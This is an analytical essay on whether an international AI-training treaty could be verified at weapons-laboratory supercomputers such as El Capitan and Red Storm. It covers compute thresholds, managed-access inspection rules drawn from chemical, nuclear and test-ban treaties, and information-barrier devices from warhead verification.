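Sandia divided its next two large machines by cabling. Intel built ASCI Red, the first computer to exceed a trillion operations a second on the TOP500 test. Eight of its 84 cabinets were "disconnect cabinets", which allowed classified and unclassified jobs to run at the same time, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*.

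*An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, by Mattson and Henry, describes a machine with most of its nodes in a central pool and a smaller block of nodes and a disk system at each end. To isolate one end, staff unplugged the cables in the nearest disconnect cabinets. The machine needed two disk systems because the Department of Energy prohibited ever connecting a disk that had held classified data to an outside network.

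Red Storm, which Cray built to Sandia's design, went into service in 2005 and made it routine to switch nodes between classified and unclassified work. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006) shows 2,688 nodes at the classified end, 2,688 at the unclassified end and 4,992 in the middle that could join either. The classified side could therefore have none of the nodes, 2,688, 7,680 or all 10,368. A changeover took about an hour (Tomkins, *Red Storm*, 2008). Sandia posted the dates of these "center section swings" on an internal website so that users could plan around them (Jefferson and Sturtevant, *Red Storm Usage Model*, 2005).

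Sandia designed the machine so that there would be little to clean between uses. Tomkins explains that the parts that changed sides had no persistent state that the classified side could write to, so a classified program could not leave data there that would survive a restart. The processing cabinets had no hard drives, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in two of six categories*. Each end kept its own disks and management workstations. When a classified disk failed, Sandia had to destroy it on site instead of returning it to the supplier. Tomkins does not describe how staff cleared the working memory. They may have switched the nodes off, since this kind of memory loses its contents without power.

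All of this was meant to stop secrets from leaking out of the classified side. Inspectors would worry instead that chips from the inspected side could be used for classified work. Unplugging the cables between the two sides prevents both. But the quick changeover that made Red Storm useful to Sandia would be a problem for inspectors, because the classified side could grow from 2,688 nodes to 7,680 within hours of an inspection. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, yet Sandia could reassign almost 5,000 nodes without moving any of them. Inspectors would need seals or cameras on the switch cabinets, or a permanent division.

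Inspectors could not rely on the machine's own records either. Stearley and Ballance (2006) complain in *A Preliminary Report on Red Storm RAS Performance* that Red Storm's management software did not adequately record how the machine had been divided in the past, so Sandia kept a separate record. Sandia found this history hard to keep even though it had no reason to falsify it.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

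Livermore now runs classified and unclassified work on separate machines. Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified companion, has 1,152 nodes with four MI300A chips each. Its 4,608 chips are about a tenth of El Capitan's total. At 40 per cent utilisation, Tuolumne would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, 10²⁵ in nine weeks and 10²⁶ in 21 months. Because it runs no classified programs, inspectors could examine its jobs much as they would in a commercial data centre, if American law allowed them access. El Capitan's roughly 44,500 chips would remain uninspected.

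El Capitan has switched networks only once, when Livermore moved it to the classified network in March 2025. Moving it back would be hard because its compute racks contain flash storage, in units called Rabbits. Red Storm was easy to switch because its compute racks had no storage. Livermore also shredded Sierra's processors, which suggests that it would not let foreigners near hardware that had run weapons codes, even after a thorough cleaning. A division by time is therefore unlikely for El Capitan.

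Before a supercomputer moves onto a classified network, while it holds nothing secret, inspectors could count its chips, record serial numbers, inspect its internal network and perhaps install meters. It is too late to do this for El Capitan and Venado. Los Alamos has not yet received Mission, so an agreement could require a period of open inspection before Mission goes onto a classified network.

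### How small the uninspected part must be

The capacity calculation for El Capitan can be turned around to find how many chips could safely go uninspected. At 40 per cent utilisation, one MI300A performs 1.24 × 10²² FLOP in a year:

980.6 trillion operations a second × 40% × 31.5 million seconds = 1.24 × 10²² FLOP

Dividing each threshold by that figure gives the largest number of chips that could train all year without reaching the threshold. The table also includes a limit of 10²³ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues propose for further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. The last column uses their assumptions for faster computation, which are 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

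| Limit on a run (FLOP) | Chips, one year | Chips, two years | Chips, five years | Chips, one year at 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 40 | 16 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 400 | 160 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

To stay under 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the uninspected part could contain only about 0.18% of El Capitan's chips. The limit would be about 1.8% for 10²⁵ FLOP and 18% for 10²⁶. Even a single chip would pass 10²² FLOP, the draft's approval threshold, in under ten months, so no uninspected part could guarantee compliance with that rule.

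The period the limit covers matters because a host could spread a training run over several years. A limit covering El Capitan's whole life would be several times stricter than the one-year figure. A five-year run would probably not be worthwhile while algorithms were improving quickly, because a run started later with better methods could overtake it. Such a long run would make more sense if the agreement had slowed research.

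The limit has to cover all of a state's uninspected chips together, because developers can split a training run between sites. If Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia each kept 8,000 chips uninspected, together they could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. The limit also has to include smaller support computers. *Red Storm Infrastructure* (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005) describes how Red Storm depended on separate clusters for displaying and storing its results, one for each side. A modern cluster for displaying results would probably contain GPUs.

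Under the draft agreement, unplugging a section of El Capitan would not exempt it from monitoring, because the draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster whether or not they are connected. A section in a separate building could have at most ten MI300A chips without being monitored. The draft caps memory as well as speed, and ten of these chips reach the memory cap, which equals the memory of 16 H100s. The parties would have to rewrite the definition of a cluster before they could divide a supercomputer this way.

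### Whether weapons work would fit

By past standards, even a small section of El Capitan could do useful weapons work. Five MI300A chips have more memory than all of ASCI Red, on which Sandia ran a 100-million-cell simulation of a weapon's fuze in 1997. Eighty chips have a peak 64-bit speed 50 times the minimum Livermore once set for reliable three-dimensional weapons simulation.

Today's designers want far more. The table compares the one-year limits with Red Storm after its 2008 upgrade and with Sierra.

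| Machine or part | Peak 64-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 chips (limit for 10²⁴) | 5 | 10 |
| 800 chips (limit for 10²⁵) | 50 | 102 |
| 8,000 chips (limit for 10²⁶) | 502 | 1,024 |
| Red Storm, 2008 | 0.29 | 79 |
| Sierra | 125 | 1,382 |

With 8,000 chips, the laboratories would have four times Sierra's peak speed and about three quarters of its memory. American designers used Sierra for years to assess the arsenal, so a serious weapons programme could probably continue under a threshold of 10²⁶, although it would lose more than four fifths of El Capitan. With 800 chips, the three laboratories would share less than half of Sierra's speed. With 80, they would have an eighth of the memory that Red Storm had in 2008.

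The loss would be greatest for the largest simulations. A simulation that fills El Capitan's memory would need cells 1.8 times as wide to fit on 8,000 chips, almost four times as wide on 800, and about eight times as wide on 80. Designers might accept the 1.8-fold increase for many purposes, but they bought El Capitan to get finer detail than Sierra could give them.

The laboratories have published few job sizes, so it is hard to judge how often they run such large jobs. In 2003, Tomkins and Camp wrote in *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System* that scientific and engineering calculations needed to run for 100 hours or more on a large part of a machine, and sometimes on all of it. An unclassified simulation of a comet striking the ocean took 48 hours on 1,500 of ASCI Red's 9,072 processors, about a sixth of the machine and close to the share of El Capitan that 8,000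 chips represent. Neither example shows how large a weapons job on El Capitan usually is. The host could tell inspectors, but it would have an incentive to exaggerate the size.

### Machines without GPUs

The laboratories could instead keep their weapons codes on machines that are poor at training AI, and leave only those machines uninspected. Lynx at Livermore and Crossroads at Los Alamos have no GPUs. Los Alamos installed Crossroads in 2023 for classified simulation and plans to replace it with Mission.

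However, an ordinary processor can now do a good deal of AI arithmetic. The Intel Xeon processors in Crossroads have matrix units, circuits that multiply tables of short numbers. Each core can perform 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle on them, compared with 32 operations at 64 bits. The TOP500 entry for Crossroads lists 660,800 cores at 1.9 billion cycles a second, so the calculation is:

660,800 cores × 1,024 operations × 1.9 billion cycles a second = 1.29 exaflops, or 1,300 H100-equivalents

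That is about 80 times the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, Crossroads would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks and 10²⁵ in seven and a half months, but would need six years to reach 10²⁶. Processors of this kind might not achieve 40 per cent, because developers have done far less to optimise large training runs for them. At 20 per cent, Crossroads would need 15 months to reach 10²⁵.

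Lynx is smaller. If its 952 nodes are similar to those of Crossroads, it has about 200 H100-equivalents and would need between four and five months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could leave both machines alone if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if it were 10²⁴ FLOP.

Switching off the matrix units would slow training, but not enough to keep a run below the lowest threshold. The processors could still do 16-bit arithmetic on their general-purpose vector circuits, at an eighth of the speed. That would leave Crossroads with about 160 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The host would also control the setting, so inspectors would need some way to check that the units stayed off.

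These machines are also much slower at simulation. El Capitan's peak 64-bit speed is 70 times that of Crossroads. The laboratories could make up the difference by buying more processors, but seventy machines like Crossroads would have about 90,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as El Capitan. On paper, Crossroads has more AI capacity for each unit of simulation speed than El Capitan does. The ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed is therefore a better test than whether a machine has GPUs. That ratio is 32 for Crossroads with its matrix units, 16 for El Capitan and 4 for Crossroads without its matrix units.

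Returning to ordinary processors would also waste years of programming. Livermore adapted its large codes to GPUs for Sierra and El Capitan. Its RAJA software lets programmers compile one version of a code for either type of chip, so Livermore would not have to rewrite every code, but designers would lose most of the speed that justified the effort. Specialised chips with fast 64-bit arithmetic and little else would suit both sides better, if a manufacturer found enough customers for them.

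### Keeping AI chips apart from other computers

Under a more general rule in Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft, states "aim to avoid" placing AI chips alongside unrelated computer hardware in declared facilities. They cite as a precedent START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. By their account, it made monitoring easier by forbidding the two countries to keep intercontinental ballistic missiles at space-launch sites. A rocket that can launch a satellite looks much like one that can carry a warhead, so it helps to keep the two kinds in separate places.

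The comparison works well for a data centre with AI chips in one room and ordinary servers in the next, but less well for El Capitan, where removing the AI chips would leave nothing to run the simulations. The drafters also call the rule "not strictly necessary", because AI chips often share buildings with other chips and moving them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

Scher and Thiergart argue against siting AI data centres at military facilities, where the host has unrelated secrets to protect from inspectors. States can easily follow this advice for new AI centres if they hear it before they build. Weapons laboratories can't follow it as easily, because their AI work draws on the same classified data as their simulations and needs the same guards and networks.

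The laboratories also have practical reasons for running classified and unclassified work on one machine. When Tomkins and Camp set out the requirements for Red Storm, Sandia's programmers wrote almost all of their codes on the unclassified side but ran much of the resulting work on the classified side. Sandia also had to provide large-scale computing to university partners. Tomkins and Camp concluded that switching a large part of one machine between the classified and unclassified sides was the "only practical way" to meet these needs. Two separate machines of that size would have cost far more, and each would have sat idle when the other was overloaded.

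Livermore has since accepted separate machines for open and secret work, using Tuolumne for unclassified work and El Capitan for classified work. Inspectors would instead want AI training separated from simulation, and the laboratories now do both with classified data. If Livermore trained an assistant on weapons documents in the inspected part, inspectors might see the documents, while training it in the uninspected part would compete with simulations for a limited number of chips. Fine-tuning needs so little computation that it would fit easily under a limit of 8,000 chips, and probably under 800, but training a large scientific model on classified data might not.

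Laboratories have accepted inefficient divisions when security required them. Around 2010, Sandia adapted part of Red Storm for national security customers who needed more protection than its ordinary classified users. Only one user or project at a time had access to this system, called Dark Storm, and its data came from outside storage at about a quarter of the speed of Red Storm's own disks. *Dark Storm* (Noe, Ballance and colleagues, 2010) explains that protecting the information mattered more than making full use of the machine. Those customers gained access to a powerful computer in return, but weapons designers asked to give up four fifths of El Capitan would get nothing comparable for themselves. Their government would have to decide that assurance about a rival's AI training was worth the loss.

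## Managed access to a classified computer hall

Even if a supercomputer were divided, inspectors would need to enter the building to check the division. Some treaties already allow foreign inspectors into secret sites under rules for managed access. The host may hide sensitive things that are irrelevant to the inspection, but it must still answer the question that brought the inspectors. Negotiators wrote these rules with chemical plants, nuclear facilities and test sites in mind, where computers are incidental to the inspection.

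### The bargain in three treaties

The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any facility, declared or undeclared. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. If China accused Livermore under such a rule, no Chinese inspectors would enter the laboratory, although China could ask to send an observer.

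The host must give the team as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches. It may protect its national security, but not to hide a violation. It can remove papers, cover equipment, limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances, or limit inspectors to a set number of buildings that they pick at random. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, for example by partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

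The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol is the standard text that gives its inspectors wider access to a state's nuclear sites. Under Article 7, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a state can ask for managed access to protect information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, or to keep commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let the agency obtain "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

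The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, is more favourable to the host. Under the text published by the Department of Justice Canada, the host makes the final decision about any access. If it restricts access, it must try to demonstrate compliance by other means, and the inspectors must report how much access they got. The host can also declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometres each. According to an American analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, inspectors may bring their equipment up to the boundary of such a site, but may enter only after showing that they cannot do their work from outside. Livermore's main site covers about three square kilometres, so it would fit inside one restricted-access site.

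### Covered screens and logged-off computers

The protections in the chemical weapons rules include covering computers and logging them off. The United States negotiated almost the same list with the IAEA, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis that Secretary of State Colin Powell sent to the president.

Letting the host log off its computers and turn off the screens before an inspection is a sensible concession at a chemical plant. The computers may hold recipes or customers' names, but the evidence of a violation is in the tanks, pipes and drains, which inspectors can still sample. In a supercomputer hall, the forbidden activity would take place on the computers themselves. If the host logged everyone off and shut the machine down before the visit, whatever program it had been running would be lost from memory. An innocent host would do the same to protect a warhead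 simulation.

Chemicals often leave traces after a clean-up, and an underground nuclear explosion can cause aftershocks and leak radioactive gas for weeks, so treaties on those subjects can allow delays. But the staff of a supercomputer could stop a training run and erase the model within hours. The table gives the delays that the three treaties allow and the amount of training El Capitan could complete in each period at 40 per cent utilisation.

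| Rule | Time before inspectors enter | Training El Capitan could complete |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, during an inspection already under way at the site | 2 hours' notice | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| IAEA, elsewhere | At least 24 hours' notice | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Test-ban inspection of a building | Up to 4 weeks after approval | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

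Under the chemical weapons timetable, a host could begin a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after hearing of the inspection, finish it, copy the model elsewhere and erase the original, with more than four days to spare. An AI agreement could set shorter times, but even two hours would be enough to stop a run and delete much of the evidence.

The host would still have to give the inspectors some other proof, which is hard to do for a computer. If inspectors suspect that a covered tank holds nerve agent, the host can lift the cover and show them that it is a water tank. Uncovering a computer cabinet would not show them whether the computer is used to train frontier AI.

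### A thin record

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) took up the idea after a chemical attack killed about 43 people in Douma. No state had requested a challenge inspection when it was published, and apparently none has taken place since. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons investigated allegations in Syria mainly through a special fact-finding mission. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody knows how a government would behave if a team arrived at a weapons laboratory.

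Test-ban inspectors have carried out only exercises, not real inspections. Their organisation staged large exercises at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008 and near the Dead Sea in Jordan in 2014, with some participants playing the host state. Participants could practise negotiating access, but those playing the host state had no real weapons secrets to protect.

In 1967, the United States ran an exercise called Field Test 34, in which Americans playing foreign inspectors visited four nuclear weapons plants and tried to tell real warheads from fakes among those sent for dismantlement. Inspectors with more access could judge the warheads better, but they also saw more classified design information. Britain and Norway avoided this problem in 2009 by using a mock warhead and swapping roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and the British playing inspectors from a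 country without nuclear weapons. These exercises did not test whether inspectors could find out what a computer had been doing.

In 2015 the IAEA investigated a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past nuclear weapons work. Iranian technicians took the samples while the agency monitored them. Iran had been altering the site since 2012, and the agency said this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Someone with access to a supercomputer could damage the evidence on it just as seriously in an afternoon.

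Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the history of nuclear arms control. He finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, and notes that states have accepted foreign inspectors and equipment close to their secrets. He thinks that with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. But that preparation includes developing a secure way to check what AI hardware does without exposing private data, which managed access alone doesn't provide. Baker also recounts that the IAEA repeatedly missed secret facilities when it concentrated on declared ones. Inspectors who visited only known supercomputers could miss secret ones in the same way.

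States have accepted deep access mainly in treaties between two equals. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues gave 31 arms control agreements scores out of 100, based on features such as the number of inspection methods and the depth of access. The top three were all between Washington and Moscow: START I with 59, New START with 57 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with 54. The scores depend on weights they chose, but they plausibly explain the result by the fact that each side had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks from the other. They expect deep access to AI systems to be much harder to justify. None of the three treaties is still in force. The last, New START, expired in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

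### The gate at Votkinsk

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors monitored a secret factory from outside. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security. The factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25. From 1988, American inspectors lived near the factory and checked any vehicle leaving it that was large enough to carry an SS-20. They could look inside a few missile containers each year, and later X-rayed the rest. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket factory in Utah. Neither team was allowed to inspect the workshops.

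This worked because a missile is about 16 metres long and has to leave the factory before anyone can deploy it. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. The exit checks in the chemical weapons rules would probably miss the drive, since people leaving the site and their private cars are exempt from inspection. The host could also use the model without taking it out of the hall.

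Monitoring the gate would work better for tracking hardware. Inspectors at the loading bay could check that no undeclared chips went in and no working ones came out, without seeing anything inside the hall. These checks would be fairly reliable at detecting the removal of 8,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. They would be less reliable at detecting the removal of the 80 chips needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, because those would fit in a van.

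### A visit to the hall

Suppose inspectors visit a hall laid out much like El Capitan's. It has 87 cabinets, each with 64 circuit boards, and each board holds eight chips, for a total of 44,544 chips. The host has shut the machine down and covered the screens. Its own staff open the cabinets while the inspectors watch.

| Step | What it proves | What it exposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
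| Count cabinets and boards | How much computing equipment is in the hall | The size of the machine | Whether there are chips elsewhere |
| Compare serial numbers with purchase records | Declared chips are present | Suppliers and delivery dates | Purchases left out of the records |
| Open cabinets chosen at random | Large discrepancies are unlikely | The layout of a few boards | Small discrepancies |
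| Seal cabinets and unused network sockets | Nobody has opened them since the last visit | Very little | What happens during repairs |
| Trace external cables | Which connections leave the hall | Part of the classified network's layout | What data the connections carry |
| Meter the power | An upper limit on total computing | When the machine is busy | Whether it was training |
| Watch staff destroy retired boards | Old chips have not gone to a secret site | How often parts fail | What the chips computed while in use |

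Most of these steps expose little about El Capitan that is not already public, but a more secretive host would disclose more. Daley warns that someone who learned how many chips a state had, how they were connected and how heavily it used them could work out how quickly it could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks were. China has never published an inventory of its weapons designers' computers, so a count of cabinets there could be a significant disclosure.

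Chip serial numbers would be hard to check in a liquid-cooled machine because a metal plate covers each chip, so inspectors would normally see only the number on the board. They could have a few boards taken apart. They could also have the chips' numbers read electronically, but this would require switching on a computer that the host controls and could program to return false numbers.

Inspectors might save time by opening ten of the 87 cabinets at random. If the host had moved 8,000 chips to a secret site and left empty boards in their place, it would have emptied about 16 cabinets, and the inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If the host had moved only 80 chips, they could all have come from one cabinet, and the chance of opening it would be 11 per cent. Inspectors would have to open 79 cabinets to raise that chance to 90 per cent, so at a threshold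 of 10²⁴ FLOP they might as well open them all.

Repairs would make it hard to keep the cabinets sealed. Faulty GPUs interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used about 16,000 chips, 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, about seven chips a day would fail in the imagined hall. Inspectors could live nearby, as they did at Votkinsk, and replace the seals after each repair. Alternatively, they could seal only the unused network sockets between full counts, but the host could then swap boards unnoticed until the next count.

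The external cables would probably lead to Los Alamos and Sandia, whose designers also use El Capitan, presumably over an encrypted classified network. Inspectors could confirm that the hall had no other connections and measure how much data passed through the permitted ones, but they could not read the data.

By the end of the visit, the inspectors would know how much computing the hall could do and what it was connected to, but not which programs had run there before they arrived. Wasil and colleagues find a similar limit for ordinary data centres. Inspectors can assess a site's size, but to detect a forbidden training run they would probably need chips that log their activity. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with employees, who might report a violation. But employees at a weapons laboratory could go to prison for describing their work to a foreigner, and the host would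 probably insist that a security officer attend.

More frequent visits would help only if inspectors could recognise training when they saw it, and the number of visits would be a political question. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Seven surprise visits a year, on random days, would have a 76 per cent chance of catching El Capitan during a 67-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and three would have a 46 per cent chance. For a 16-hour run of 10²⁴ FLOP, even seven visits would have only about a 1 per cent chance. These figures assume that the host gets no warning; with two hours' notice, it could pause the run.

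### Training on an isolated machine

A supercomputer could still train a model after inspectors confirmed that it was completely isolated, because the staff could load the training data, disconnect every external cable and let the machine run for months. A defender of managed access could reply that inspectors should control what enters and leaves the hall, since the data has to be brought in and the finished model taken out.

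Keeping training data out of the hall would be difficult because the amount of data is so small. The 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, and the largest commercial drives can hold more than 100. If inspectors asked to read every incoming drive, the host would object that some contained weapons data. A limit on network traffic would not help much either, because a designer at Los Alamos who copied all of El Capitan's memory once would transfer about a hundred times as much data as the training text.

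The host might also be able to produce some of the necessary data inside the hall, since commercial language models like those on Venado can generate text for training other models. With a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, El Capitan could generate 14.8 trillion tokens in about three days, even at a tenth of its peak speed. A model trained only on that text would probably be worse than one trained on a broad collection of human writing. But developers already use model-generated text for much of their post-training, so a host that wanted to improve an existing model might need to bring in very little data.

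It would be easier to control what leaves the hall. The American laboratories already destroy classified disks on site, so a rule that no storage device may leave intact would require little change, and inspectors could watch the shredding without learning what was on the disks. Unlike the chemical weapons rules, this one would have to apply to people, so the host's guards could search everyone at the door while inspectors watched. But the two-terabyte model could leave over the encrypted network. If the parties disconnected the hall from that network, designers from the two laboratories in New Mexico would have to travel to California to use El Capitan.

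How useful this control is depends on what the other parties fear. If they worry that the host will copy a model to thousands of other computers or sell it, keeping it in the hall would prevent most of the harm. But a government could also use a model inside the hall, for example to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and take out only a few pages of results. To rule that out, the inspecting party would need evidence that the host had not trained the model at all.

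## Automated checks that report only whether a rule was broken

The best evidence that a machine has not trained a model is in its programs and data, which the host cannot show inspectors. Since the 1990s, arms control researchers have worked on the similar problem of letting inspectors confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear weapon without learning the weapon's design. Their solution was the information barrier, a device or procedure that takes in secret measurements and reports only a simple result, such as pass or fail. If engineers could build one for a supercomputer, that would disprove the argument's fourth premise, that no form of controlled access can settle the question without exposing secrets.

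### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify plutonium and uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes, some of it still in the form of weapon parts. The three parties considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded, according to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001), that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Even a written declaration of the material's properties would have violated Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

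They agreed instead that an instrument would take the measurements, keep them hidden, and compare them with unclassified reference values. Inspectors would learn only whether each result was above or below the reference. American and Russian specialists then designed such an instrument, the AVNG, which detects neutrons and gamma rays. It checks whether plutonium is present, whether the plutonium's mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, and whether there is more than an agreed amount (Luke, 2010, *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*). The United States paid for the AVNG. The Institute of Experimental Physics at Sarov built it and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur, 2019, *AVNG*), seven years after the initiative had ended.

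Britain and Norway held three exercises from 2008 to 2010, including one in 2009 with a mock warhead (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012). They also developed an information barrier, a device that measured gamma rays and showed a green or red light. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so the device had no real design to protect.

Such exercises also test whether people trust the procedure. The United States and Britain staged a mock dismantlement in 2010 and 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the participants' confidence was easy to disrupt.

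### Comparing an object with a genuine warhead

A large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three AVNG tests even if it were not part of a warhead. A stricter approach compares the object with a template, which is a warhead already known to be genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to do this without recording the secret measurements. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

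Their method fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, where some of the neutrons form bubbles. Suppose one detector would form 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way and 700 behind a genuine warhead. The host secretly loads that detector with 500 bubbles beforehand, and loads the others to make up their own shortfalls. A genuine warhead then brings every detector's total to 1,200, so the inspector sees a blank image. A fake would leave some totals too high or too low.

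The host could prepare detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares one set of detectors for each object, including the template, and the inspector assigns the sets to the objects at random. With ten objects, a host who presented nine fakes and nine matching false sets would succeed only if the inspector assigned the one honest set to the template. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate that the host would escape detection 19 per cent of the time if a mismatched object had a 10 per cent chance of passing. Three independent rounds would reduce that to less than 1 per cent.

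Glaser, Barak and Goldston had tested the method only in simulation. Philippe and colleagues tried it in a laboratory with small cubes of aluminium and steel arranged under a hood. An arrangement identical to the template produced a blank image, apart from random noise. The detectors clearly exposed three fakes, in which the researchers had reversed the arrangement, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for a fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. Random noise alone would produce a deviation that large about once in 77 tests. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small differences, and further research with nuclear materials.

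*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, identifies several weaknesses in the original proposal. The test shows only that the objects are alike, so if the template were an empty container, a set of empty containers would pass. Inspectors would need some other reason to trust the template, such as having chosen it from a missile in service. A failed test would also reveal part of the secret pattern, so it is risky to demonstrate that the equipment can reject a fake. And if the objects were always slightly out of line with the detectors, an inspector could combine many passed tests to gradually reconstruct some of the design.

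### The double trust problem

The host must know that an information barrier leaks nothing, and the inspecting party must know that it reports truthfully. If the inspecting party builds the device, the host will worry about a hidden transmitter, and if the host builds it, the inspecting party will worry that it always reports compliance. Each side would like to examine the device after the other has finished with it, but the host can no longer release it once it has measured something secret.

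The Trilateral Initiative gave the host the stronger position, because the country where a device was to operate would manufacture it and certify that it leaked no secrets. Inspectors then had to confirm that the device worked as claimed, a task known as authentication, which Shea called the agency's most challenging. The parties planned to test the device on some plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail. But a rigged device could be designed to detect a test and work correctly only then, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests.

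The zero-knowledge method avoids some of this difficulty because its detectors contain no electronics. The host makes more of them than it needs, and the inspector picks some to take home and examine before any of them has recorded a secret. This works for a glass tube of gel but is harder for a modern processor, which has billions of transistors. A manufacturer can sabotage a processor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the visible layout.

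Luke, who worked on the AVNG at Livermore, concluded that adversaries can design a measuring device together. He also thought the project had taken much too long, partly because of budgets and policy decisions outside the engineers' control. He was scathing about calls for general research into "advanced information barriers", arguing that designers have to know exactly what a barrier will measure and how that measurement could reveal a secret. The AVNG's designers agreed from the start on the three properties it would measure. They took the need for a barrier for granted, so Russia did not have to analyse what the measurements might reveal. A device for a supercomputer would have to answer an equally specific question, and "is this machine being used for frontier AI?" is far too vague.

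### A barrier inside the computer hall

A more precise question is whether any training run on the machine exceeded the threshold. A device that answered it might work as follows:

1. Before the machine holds secrets, the two sides attach the device to the links between chips, or to the chips themselves. They count the chips and seal the connections so that none can bypass it.
2. While jobs run, the device records the data on the links or the arithmetic the chips perform.
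3. It sorts training from other work.
4. It adds up the operations in every session that trained the same model, even if the sessions were months apart.
5. It compares the largest total with the threshold.
6. On an agreed date it sends out "no run above the threshold", or an alarm, through a link the host can also read. Everything else it has recorded stays in the hall.

Because the records never leave the facility, the device could examine the contents of a weapons simulation, which no outside meter could do. It should therefore classify jobs more accurately than power readings allow. But the inspectors could not see its mistakes. If a host disguised AI training as a shock-wave calculation and the device failed to detect it, the inspectors would receive the same message as in a year without violations.

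They could test the device on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified companion, with training programs that should raise an alarm and unclassified simulations that should not. Both would play the same role as the plutonium samples. But only the host could test the device on the weapons codes, and the host would say whether an alarm there was false.

Tracking one model across many sessions would also be difficult. A host could save the parameters in scrambled form, then unscramble them weeks later and resume training under another job name. The device would have to recognise the two jobs as parts of one run.

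The device would also have to analyse traffic as it passed or examine random samples, because the network can carry too much data to store. Each El Capitan chip has a network link that can carry 25 gigabytes a second, so all the links together could carry about 1.1 million gigabytes a second. At that rate, a store as large as the machine's entire memory would fill up in under six seconds.

### Proposed hardware

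Baker and colleagues describe several kinds of hardware that could perform such checks, including security features built into the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects a program from the rest of the system and can produce a signed record of what ran. Some AI chips already have such features. Baker and colleagues think these features could be the most precise source of evidence, but warn that some technical problems are unsolved and that one side may not trust the suppliers. Chinese inspectors, for instance, would have to trust a record signed by an American chip in an American weapons laboratory.

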